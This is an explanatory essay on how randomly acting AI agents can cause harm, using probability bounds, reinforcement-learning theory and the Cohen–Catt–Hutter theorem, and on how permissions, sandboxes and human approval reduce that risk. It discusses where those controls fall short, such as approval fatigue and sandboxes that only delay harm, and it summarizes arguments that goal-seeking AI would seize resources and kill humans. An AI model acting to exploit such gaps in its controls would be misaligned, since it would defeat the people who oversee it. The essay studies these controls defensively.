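# Random action in autonomous systems and how sandboxes, permissions and human approval can bound it

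## What random action is and what can be limited

An autonomous system acts at random when chance at least partly determines what it does next. Random action has become a practical concern because companies now run AI agents, programs built around a language model that can execute commands, edit files and send messages without a person directing each step. Some people think such a system will eventually cause harm if its actions become aimless, while others think aimless action mostly accomplishes nothing. Engineers restrict what these systems can do, and a simple early form of these restrictions appeared in a testing program from 1983.

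### The Macintosh Monkey

Steve Capps, a programmer on Apple's original Macintosh team, wrote a program called the Monkey to find bugs. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld recalls in *Monkey Lives* that the machine had 128K of memory, of which applications could use about 90K. The drawing program MacPaint was always close to running out of memory, and the team had trouble reproducing the sequences of events that crashed it. Capps had been working on a way to replay recorded mouse and keyboard events for a tutorial. The Monkey used the same method to send random events to whatever application was open, clicking and dragging all over the screen.

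The team thought a good application should survive a night of random input from the Monkey. Even without a crash, a run usually lasted no more than 20 minutes because the Monkey would eventually select Quit. Bill Atkinson then proposed a system flag called MonkeyLives, which indicated that the Monkey was running. MacPaint and other applications checked the flag and disabled Quit, along with some other areas the team wanted the Monkey to avoid. The Monkey could then run all night or longer. Random testing has since become an ordinary part of software engineering.

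An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. The Monkey barely observed its surroundings, but it repeatedly chose actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formal definition, in which at each time step *t* the agent observes a state *s*, the situation it faces, and selects an action *a* from a finite set *A*. The action space is the set of all actions the agent can take at that moment, here *A*.

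In current AI, the agent is usually a language model that acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named operation such as reading a file or deleting a record. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, ties the action space to the tools an agent may use and its permissions on those tools. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action space than one that can also write to it. Computer-use agents have the largest action space because they can scroll, click and type, and so can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser. Their action space is roughly the same as the Monkey's, but they are much better at choosing actions from it.

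### Actions without a way back

An action is irreversible if neither the agent nor its operators can later undo its effects. IMDA observes that an agent can reschedule a meeting it scheduled wrongly, but an email to someone outside the company is harder to take back, and a signed contract creates obligations.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, gives a more careful test of reversibility for actions with uncertain outcomes. An action is strongly reversible if, from every possible outcome, some plan can end only in the original state and never loses the possibility of getting there. It is weakly reversible if, from every possible outcome, some plan might lead back. It is irreversible if it fails even the weak test in every relevant state. Because a single outcome with no way back is enough to fail, an action that nearly always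 turns out fine can still count as irreversible.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) treats reversibility as a matter of degree instead. Its learner takes an action, waits a fixed number of steps, and records a 1 if it has returned to the earlier state and a 0 otherwise. With enough visits, the running average approaches the probability of returning in that time. This probability is easier to measure than whether a plan for returning exists, but a score near zero may mean either that there is no way back or only that the agent seldom found one, which will often happen if it acts at random.

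A trap is a state, or group of states, that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. Quit was a trap for the Monkey, although anyone on the team could start the application again in the morning. *TW-CRL* (2025) describes a robot that pushes an object off a table and then has no action left that would complete its task. Typically, the robot receives no negative reward for the error. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) builds a trap into a simulated navigation task, using a region along the route that pulls the agent inward with more force than it can exert. An agent that enters too slowly to coast through stays there permanently. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that cannot recover from its own destruction.

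Some theorists include harm in the definition of a trap. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap by the loss it causes, which grows in proportion to time. In her example, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* moves the agent to a second state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. It is useful to separate irreversibility from harm, because a state with no exit need not do any damage. When the Monkey chose Quit, the Macintosh team lost some testing time, but Quit also protected MacPaint in a sense, since the Monkey could do no more damage once the run had ended. The team disabled Quit in order to expose MacPaint to hours of the Monkey's other actions.

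### Uniform choice, sampling and exploration

A random action is one that a system selects by chance from its action space, whether or not all actions are equally likely. People use "random" for at least three procedures that behave quite differently.

The simplest method is a uniform choice, in which every action has the same probability, but the result depends on how the actions are listed. The Macintosh screen measured 512 by 342 dots, or 175,104 in all, so a click at a uniformly random point would land in a given box 20 dots square about once in 438 tries. A larger box would get proportionally more clicks. According to Hertzfeld, Capps soon refined the Monkey so that set percentages of its events were menu commands, window drags and so on. In an invented example, if one event in five were a menu command and the menus held thirty equally likely commands, Quit would come up about once in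 150 events. Both methods are random, but they can take very different numbers of tries to reach the same action.

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training and are very uneven. After a request to list the files in a folder, a competent model puts nearly all the probability on commands that list files. Unlikely continuations keep a small probability, although many programs exclude the least likely tokens and some always take the most likely one. Because the software draws one token at a time, an unlikely token early in a command can change what the whole tool call does. IMDA calls agents built on language models "non-deterministic" and warns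 that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several of them work together.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, uses randomness on purpose. A learner that always repeats the best action it knows may never discover a better one, so designers make it explore. In ε-exploration, the learner takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. Exploration happens mostly during training, whereas a deployed language model may keep sampling for as long as it is in use.

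Random action is acceptable where failure does little harm. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent that loses an Atari game can play again, while a robot that drives off a cliff may never learn from the mistake. Plaut and colleagues object that nearly all of learning theory assumes errors are recoverable, which lets algorithms "cheerfully try all possible behaviors". *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) similarly criticizes the field's habit of studying only ergodic environments, roughly those in which an agent can always get back to where it was.

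*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in an ergodic environment, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gives every action some probability will visit every state in the limit. This includes bad states, though the agent can leave them again. The prospects are worse in environments with traps. Kosoy observes that learning algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they are to succeed across a wide enough class of environments.

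She also mentions a case in which all actions are safe, even random ones. A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem with no changing states, so an agent has nowhere to get stuck. A purely random policy may earn very little there, but it does no lasting damage. The risk of random action therefore depends largely on which actions an agent has and what they do.

### Mistakes

A mistake is an action that nobody intended, and it need not be random. IMDA notes that an agent can call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input, and one of its examples is an agent that makes an appointment for the wrong date. An agent that reads 3/4 as 3 April when its user means 4 March may do so every time, without any chance involved. The Monkey, by contrast, made no mistake when it hit Quit, because it was doing exactly what Capps had built it to do.

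In language models, random action and mistakes overlap because random sampling can produce a wrong command. Running the same request several times often helps to identify the cause, since sampling errors tend to change or disappear while misreadings of the request tend to recur.

A risk estimate based on uniformly random action can't simply be applied to an agent that is competent and occasionally wrong, because such an agent's mistakes cluster around its task. An agent tidying a disk is already deleting folders, so it takes only a small slip to delete the wrong one, whereas a program typing random characters is very unlikely to produce a working delete command at all.

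The same limits work for both unlikely random draws and confused plans, because a limit applies to an action regardless of its cause. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a manual page for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes an example. Even when users turn off the agent's permission prompts, a command to remove the root of the file system or the user's home directory still triggers one, as a "circuit breaker against model error".

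The same page distinguishes these rules from instructions. The Claude Code program enforces permission rules, while text in the prompt affects only what the model tries to do. Instructions may well reduce mistakes, since a model may act on a warning, but they have no effect on an agent that picks its actions purely at random. The Monkey could not follow an instruction to avoid Quit, so the team changed the applications.

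### Three places to intervene

Suppose a coding agent is clearing temporary files from a project and, by chance or by mistake, produces a command that would delete the user's home folder.

Permission scoping limits what an agent can do by granting it only certain operations on certain resources for a certain time. If the agent has no permission to delete anything outside the project, a command to do so will fail. Permission scoping usually follows the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. The MonkeyLives flag was an early, informal version of permission scoping, and it worked only in applications whose programmers had included a check for it.

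A sandbox is an execution environment, enforced from outside the agent, that limits what running code can read, change or contact. For example, if the sandbox blocks access to the home folder, an agent can still run a delete command, but the command can't delete anything in that folder.

Human approval lets a proposed action run only after a person accepts it. A user who reads the command closely can refuse a harmful one, but people who have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, stop looking closely. This is known as approval fatigue.

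These controls are easy to confuse, partly because products combine them. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page about its coding agent Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundaries, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Anthropic lists its "ask" rules under permissions, next to "allow" and "deny", although an ask rule is a form of human approval. The effect of each control matters more than its label. Approving an action, for instance, does not limit what it can affect. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

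A little arithmetic makes the division clearer. The chance of harm per action is the probability that the next action causes the unwanted outcome, given that it has not happened yet. If the agent picks action *a* with probability π(*a*), and *a* causes the outcome with probability *h*(*a*), then the chance of harm is the sum over the action space:

$$p = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a)\,h(a)$$

In an invented example, an agent chooses uniformly at random among ten actions. One always wipes a database and the other nine are harmless, so *p* is 0.1. Permission scoping removes the dangerous action from *A*, which lowers *p* to zero as long as none of the remaining nine can wipe the database by another route. A sandbox that contains 99 wipes in 100 lowers *h* for that action from 1 to 0.01, and *p* to 0.001. A reviewer who stops four wipes in five lowers *p* to 0.02. A limit's miss rate is the share of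 harmful actions it fails to stop. Here it is zero for the permissions, 1 in 100 for the sandbox and 1 in 5 for the reviewer.

Removing an action also makes the agent choose the remaining actions more often. If a second action among the ten were dangerous, its share of the draws would rise from one in ten to one in nine. The effect was larger for the Monkey, which could keep running for the rest of the night once it could no longer choose Quit.

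Two questions remain. The first is whether unrestricted random action does end in harm. Even a *p* of one in a thousand yields one bad outcome per thousand actions on average, and a fast program can take a thousand actions quickly. The second is how far permissions, sandboxes and approval can lower *p* in practice, and whether they keep it that low when the agent is looking for a way to finish its task instead of choosing actions at random.

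## The case that unrestricted random action ends in harm

The argument that random action must eventually end in harm takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent's chance of harm per action never falls below some number *p* greater than zero. The agent gets through its first action without harm with probability at most 1 − *p*. If it does, the second action again carries a chance of at least *p*, so the agent gets through both with probability at most (1 − *p*)². After *n* actions,

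$$\Pr(\text{no harm in } n \text{ actions}) \le (1-p)^n$$

and the right-hand side tends to zero as *n* grows. An agent that never stops acting therefore causes the harm with probability 1. Mathematicians say it does so "almost surely", since an endless run of luck remains conceivable but has probability zero. The actions need not be independent of each other, because *p* already refers to the next action given that nothing has gone wrong so far.

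Suppose *p* is constant at one in a million. The chance that the agent has caused the harm is about 9.5% after 100,000 actions and 63% after a million. It passes 50% at about 693,000 actions and 99% at about 4.6 million. An agent that acts once a second takes a million actions in eleven and a half days. A thousand copies take that many between them in less than 17 minutes, so a widely used product can be almost certain to cause the harm even when the risk from each action is very small.

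Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can make advanced AI permanently safe, made a version of this argument on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes and whoever interacts with it. He compared this to a perpetual motion device and doubted that complex software could be like that. Mathematically, he is right that a small chance of error, repeated forever without shrinking, eventually leads to an error. But this doesn't show that the chance never shrinks, or that the error would be serious.

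The argument still works when some actions carry no chance of harm, as long as the agent, whatever state it is in, has at least some fixed chance *q* of causing the harm within its next *k* actions. For example, a coding agent may have to move to the wrong folder before a delete command can do any damage, so its next action is sometimes safe. The agent's chance of getting through *m* blocks of *k* actions without causing the harm is at most (1 − *q*)^*m*. If the harm takes two wrong actions in a row, each with a chance of one in a thousand, then *q* is one in a million for each pair of actions, and the chance of harm is at least 63% after two million actions.

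### When the chance of harm shrinks

If the chance of harm keeps shrinking towards zero, the bound does not help, and whether harm eventually occurs depends on how fast that chance shrinks.

Suppose the chance of harm at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), so that it is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The agent's chances of getting through these steps are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and when we multiply them nearly everything cancels:

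$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\cdots\times\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The probability of avoiding harm tends to zero, so harm is still certain in the long run even though each step is safer than the one before. The average time until harm occurs is infinite, because a few agents last so long that they raise the average without limit.

Now suppose the chance is 1/(*t* + 1)², which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product becomes

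$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

and this tends to 1/2. Half of all such agents never cause the harm at all, however long they run. Nearly all the danger comes at the beginning.

| Actions taken | No harm yet, constant chance of 1 in 100 | No harm yet, chance of 1/(*t* + 1) | No harm yet, chance of 1/(*t* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
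| 100 | 36.6% | 0.99% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability theory, generalize this contrast. If the probabilities of an infinite sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, although its first thirty terms add up to only about 3. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is finite and never exceeds 0.645.

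The lemmas apply here if an operator repairs the damage each time and lets the agent continue, and if each step's chance of harm is unaffected by what happened earlier. On the slower schedule, the agent keeps causing harm forever, at longer and longer intervals. On the faster one, it causes harm an average of 0.645 times over an endless run, and eventually stops. A finite sum guarantees that the harm stops recurring but doesn't rule it out, so it offers little protection if a single occurrence is enough to destroy the company.

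The independence condition matters too. Suppose a coin toss at installation decides whether an agent has a bug that makes it corrupt a file every day. On any given day, the probability of a corrupted file is 1/2, so the sum of the probabilities over all days is infinite. Yet half of the agents never corrupt anything. The chance of harm given a clean record drops to zero after the first clean day. A version of the lemmas that uses these conditional probabilities doesn't need independence, and it gives the right answer here.

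In practice, the chance of harm per action may shrink as the agent learns, as its designers reduce its exploration, or as engineers fix faults. If engineers halve the chance every month while use stays level, the sum of the monthly risks is finite. If use also doubles every month, the monthly risk stays the same. There may also be no minimum chance of harm above zero to begin with. A program that excludes unlikely tokens gives some commands a probability of exactly zero in a given situation, though the same commands may be likely in another.

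### Measured failure rates

Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to real AI agents, though for task failure rather than harm. Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every human-minute of work, which makes the 50% horizon a half-life. He reasoned that a long task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes.

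Ord has since changed his mind. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses fitted the more flexible curve

$$S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$$

in which *S*(*t*) is the chance of getting through a task of length *t*, *s* sets the time scale, and κ = 1 gives back the constant risk. A κ below 1 means that the risk declines as the task goes on. Hamilton (2026) reported values between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans, and Ord concluded that AI agents probably don't have a constant rate of failure after all.

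The difference is large for long tasks. At ten times the half-life, the success rate is about 0.1% with a constant risk and about 6% with κ = 0.6. But as long as κ is above zero, the total risk still grows without bound and *S*(*t*) still tends to zero.

It isn't clear that the risk within a task declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a curve drawn across many tasks reflects both how risk changes during a task and how tasks differ. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and each has its own constant risk of failure. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the attempts still running later are mostly at easy ones. The combined failure rate falls even though the risk within each task stays the same. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, but a single time-horizon curve cannot. Similarly, the accident rate of a fleet of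 deployed agents may fall over time only because the most dangerous agents have already had their accidents.

### Walking along a cliff

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook contains a well-known example of an agent moving at random next to a hazard. The agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, and a cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. It can move up, down, left or right, and it loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes straight back to the start.

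The agent uses ε-exploration with ε = 0.1, so one move in ten is random. The shortest route runs right along the edge. On each edge square, the agent has a 10% chance of moving at random and, if it does, a one in four chance of moving down. That makes a 2.5% chance of falling. Over ten edge squares the chance of at least one fall is

$$1-(0.975)^{10}\approx 22\%$$

This slightly simplifies the walk, because a random move can also send the agent backwards or upwards and so change how long it spends at the edge.

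Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods on this grid. Q-learning estimates how good each move would be if the agent always chose the best move afterwards. On that assumption the best route runs along the edge, so the agent walks there and occasionally falls off. Sarsa estimates how good each move is given how the agent actually behaves, including its random moves, and learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's route would be better if the agent made no random moves, but Q-learning scores worse during learning because of the falls.

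Sarsa's detour greatly reduces the agent's risk without making it any less random. One row back from the edge, a fall takes two random downward moves in a row, and the chance of that from any given square is 1 in 1,600. The risk is still above zero, so an agent that made the crossing forever would eventually fall, though much later than if it walked along the edge.

The textbook notes that both methods would settle on the optimal route if ε were gradually reduced. Whether the agent would ever stop falling depends on how quickly ε shrinks. If ε on the edge shrinks like 1/*t*, its sum is infinite and the agent keeps falling forever, though ever more rarely. If it shrinks like 1/*t*², the falls eventually stop, but the usual guarantee of correct learning no longer holds, because it requires the learner to keep updating its estimate for every move in every square, including the step off the cliff.

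### Why resets hide the problem

In the textbook version, a fall only lowers the agent's score, which shows up as a dip in the learning curve, and the agent starts again. If each attempt at the crossing has a 22% chance of ending in a fall, the agent falls about 29 times for every hundred times it reaches the goal. The chapter also reports runs of 100,000 crossings, and a learner that walked along the edge throughout such a run would fall roughly 29,000 times. If the first fall ended the run permanently, about 92% of such agents would be gone by the end of ten crossings.

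According to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, episodic training typically provides a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of operation. For a real robot, it might be practical to intervene only every few hours to few days, which is every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. The paper objects that the usual setup "hides the costs of assuming oracle resets". When the researchers made resets rare, existing methods struggled and often got stuck.

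*Leave no Trace* (2017) notes that resetting a physical robot requires either a hard-coded routine or a person who puts everything back by hand, and proposes that the agent learn to do it instead. That works as long as the agent's actions can be reversed. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot arm that has to call a human after pushing an object out of its reach, and judges a learner partly by how few such calls it needs.

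*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) takes a similar approach by counting resets against the learner, separately from lost reward. The paper treats a reset as a way to "forgive" a mistake, and compares the learner with an ideal policy that gets no resets once it is in use. This seems the right comparison for a deployed agent, since one that had a high average score in training but fell 29,000 times should not be put near a real cliff.

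### Ergodicity

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object to the usual assumption that the environment is ergodic, meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They think this rarely holds in interesting practical problems, because most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them properly.

In most environments, they write, there is always a very small but nonzero chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system, which is the elementary argument again. So instead of requiring perfect safety, they let the user choose an acceptable probability of being able to get home.

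A reward process is also called ergodic when the average reward across a very large number of identical agents running the same policy, taken at one moment, equals the average reward of a single agent over time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* uses a delivery robot to show how the two averages can differ. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A trip by the direct route lasts only 10 steps, but it leads through crowded streets, and on average one such trip in 100 ends with a passer-by wrecking the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps.

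The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Counting the deliveries it misses once destroyed, its average total falls behind that of the safe route by the 23rd trip and never exceeds about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

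The same effect can occur without destruction. In another of the paper's examples, a player bets on a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Someone who stakes everything each time gains 5% a round on average. But a win and a loss multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so most players eventually lose almost everything, while a few win enough to keep the average rising. In a simulation of ten randomly chosen players, all ended close to zero.

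An operator with a single robot or production database gets one sequence of outcomes, not the average of many. A low average loss per action is therefore little reassurance if a single loss can end operation permanently.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

The argument so far has assumed that the chance of harm stays above some minimum, or at least shrinks slowly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter derive something like this minimum from the learner's goal. Their theorem, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, concerns an agent that picks an action at each time step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent must cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an environment may change over time, may be mostly hidden from the agent, and may never reset.

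The value of a policy is the expected future reward from following it, with distant rewards counting for less, scaled so that 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its policy's value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. For example, if one button pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pressing the better button tends to 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep pressing the worse button occasionally, as long as the share of such presses shrinks to zero.

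This standard is modest because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets it easily, since no policy could do better from there. Kosoy's remark that exploring learners end up in every trap was about stronger guarantees, which compare an agent with what it could have achieved from the beginning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider their own result more substantial because it applies even to the weaker standard.

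Another assumption is that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't settle into near-maximum reward for good. Without this assumption, an agent might secure near-maximum reward permanently and reasonably stop exploring.

The Try Everything Lemma follows from this. If a situation keeps recurring forever and a computer program could recognize it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan in that situation, for any finite number of consecutive steps, infinitely many times.

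The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan five times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries the plan a sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second one, it could always get a value of 1 by trying the plan again, but the no-heaven assumption keeps its actual value below 1 by a gap that never closes. The second environment is computable, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to close that gap in every computable environment, so it can't have stopped after five tries. The same reasoning works for any other number of tries.

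One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

The final step uses the elementary bound again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter count an event as accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event, within a fixed number of steps, with probability at least ε. Here ε is a fixed number above zero, unrelated to the exploration rate. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event has still not happened by at most 1 − ε, so over infinitely many attempts that chance falls to zero. Hence, with probability 1, any event either happens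 or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents the result is slightly weaker and covers only events whose opportunities recur in at least a fixed proportion of time steps.

The event in the paper's title is the destruction of the agent. If the agent survives because it can no longer bring about its own destruction, the authors call it incapacitated, since an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of ability to reach that point. They admit that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. But the theorem covers any event, whether harmful, like the deletion of a customer database, or good.

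### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns agents that can never rule anything out, and such agents are known. The paper reviews three algorithms proven to be asymptotically optimal, all of which satisfy the Try Everything Lemma even without the no-heaven assumption. One of them, Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by how credible it is, and acts for a while as if it were true.

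Ordinary ε-exploration doesn't qualify in such general environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter mention a learner that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, in an environment where some feature appears only at exponentially spaced times. If those times are steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of exploring at them are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner explores that feature only finitely often, so it may never learn what the feature does or be harmed by it.

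The theorem doesn't predict when harm will occur. If an agent tried a dangerous plan once a year, and each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful attempt would reach 50% after about 693 years. The theorem would also hold if the agent tried the plan once a century, or at intervals that kept getting longer. Estimating the chance of harm by a given date requires values for ε and the number of attempts, which the theorem doesn't provide.

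It also doesn't apply to an agent that stops exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may eventually decide that exploring further isn't worthwhile. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give a simplified example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever, and it values each step's reward at 0.9 times that of the step before. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth about 0.59 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward has risen to 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent switches to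 action 0 permanently.

In doing so it accepts a chance of about 1 in 103 that it is missing out on double the reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent could never accept that chance, so it has to keep exploring, and the theorem shows that this ends in harm in a dangerous world. The same paper proposes an agent named Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, and Plaut and colleagues likewise have their learner ask for help.

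A deployed language model is usually even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. It mostly isn't adjusting itself to maximize a reward while in use, and nobody has shown that it would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Its randomness comes from sampling, so the elementary argument is the relevant one, but it applies only if the chance of harm never falls below some fixed positive value. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to build a learner that explores without limit in an environment with traps, but weak evidence about a coding agent that occasionally samples an unlikely token.

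### Making the harm inaccessible

Engineers can choose in advance between the two possibilities the theorem leaves. If no action or sequence of actions available to an agent can wipe the database, that outcome is inaccessible from the start, and the database survives even if the agent tries everything it can do infinitely often. Limiting the action space is in this sense a deliberate incapacitation. It also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that can't delete records can't delete the ones its user wants removed.

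If one route to a harmful outcome is blocked, an agent that tries everything will eventually take any other route that remains available. Limits that make harm less likely but not impossible only delay it. If each action has a one in a million chance of causing harm, a reviewer or sandbox that stops 99 of every 100 harmful actions lowers that chance to one in a hundred million. The chance of harm after a million actions then drops from 63% to about 1%, but after a hundred million actions it is back at 63%.

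That is enough for many purposes, because real agents don't run forever. This suggests limiting *n* as well as *p*. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and a fatal one pass through the same state and take the same action there, and conclude that safety can depend on how many times an agent visits a state. A list of allowed states and actions can't express this, but a permission that expires can at least cap the number of attempts. With *p* at one in a million, an agent whose permissions expire after 10,000 actions has about a 1% chance of causing the harm.

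## The case that random action alone is mostly harmless

A chance of harm can be greater than zero and still be too small to matter. If each action has a probability *p* of 10⁻²⁰ of causing a given harm, an agent that takes a million actions a second needs about 2.2 million years to reach an even chance of causing it. People who think random action is mostly harmless can therefore accept the (1 − *p*)^*n* argument, as long as *p* is this small for the outcomes they worry about.

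People who expect random action alone to be mostly harmless have a good reason. To empty a company's bank account, a program has to open the right site, log in with the right password, find the right form and enter a valid account number. Very few sequences of actions do this, so a system that picks its actions at random will nearly always get an error message instead. On this view, serious harm requires optimization, which means searching through many possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some measure.

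### Finite monkeys

The infinite monkey theorem states that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type the complete works of Shakespeare. The proof is the same as the elementary argument about harm. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) calculated what a limited number of monkeys could type before the heat death of the universe.

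On a keyboard with *K* keys, a monkey typing at random needs about *K*^*L* keystrokes on average to produce a given text of *L* characters, and *M* monkeys typing at once take 1/*M* as long. Woodcock and Falletta assumed 30 keys and one keystroke per second, day and night. They also assumed that each chimpanzee would work for a billion seconds, or a little over 30 years, and that the population would stay at 200,000 until the heat death of the universe in 10¹⁰⁰ years.

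A single chimpanzee hitting keys at random has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its lifetime. For "I chimp, therefore I am", which has 23 characters, the chance is about 10⁻²⁵, although the whole chimpanzee population would almost certainly type it before the end of the universe. The children's book *Curious George* has about 1,800 words, and the chance that any chimpanzee ever types it is about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁴³.

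Extra time helps little, because each additional character makes the wait 30 times longer. On these assumptions, the chimpanzees make about 6 × 10¹¹² keystrokes, enough to expect one copy of a given text of 76 characters. A million times as many keystrokes would raise that length to only 80 characters. Woodcock told CNN that the infinite result is true but "has no relevance to our own universe", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare, Study Finds*.

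That calculation is for one exact text, but many different texts may cause the same harm. If a million different strings would do the same damage, the chance per attempt is a million times higher. This makes no practical difference for a text as long as *Curious George*, but it matters a lot for short strings. A chimpanzee typing at random would need about 22,000 keystrokes on average, or six hours, to produce any one of a million seven-letter words.

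### Optimization as the source of danger

The usual arguments for catastrophic risk from AI are about systems that pursue goals. Grace (2022) outlines the standard case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before criticizing it. The first premise of that case is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many different agents would seek power because it is useful for a wide variety of goals. Thorstad lists several attempts to prove something like this formally in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, including one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015. These arguments don't apply to an agent that acts purely at random, because it has no goal that power would help it achieve.

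Rob Bensinger discusses random plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, also published. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Carrying out the plan, he writes, "would kill all humans, with very high probability".

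He gives three reasons. A plan that achieves something so difficult usually involves acquiring knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. It is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Human bodies and the food, water and air they need are resources, and living humans are potential threats. He concludes that "the danger is in the cognitive work" and does not depend on any special feature of agents.

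Bensinger's plan is random only among plans that succeed, so his argument doesn't imply that random plans in general are deadly. A plan drawn at random from all possible plans would almost certainly do nothing of interest. Suppose the shortest plan for the brain emulation takes 10,000 bits to write down. Tossing a coin for each bit would produce that plan about once in 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts. Anyone who has a working plan must have found it some other way, and finding it is the optimization that worries Bensinger.

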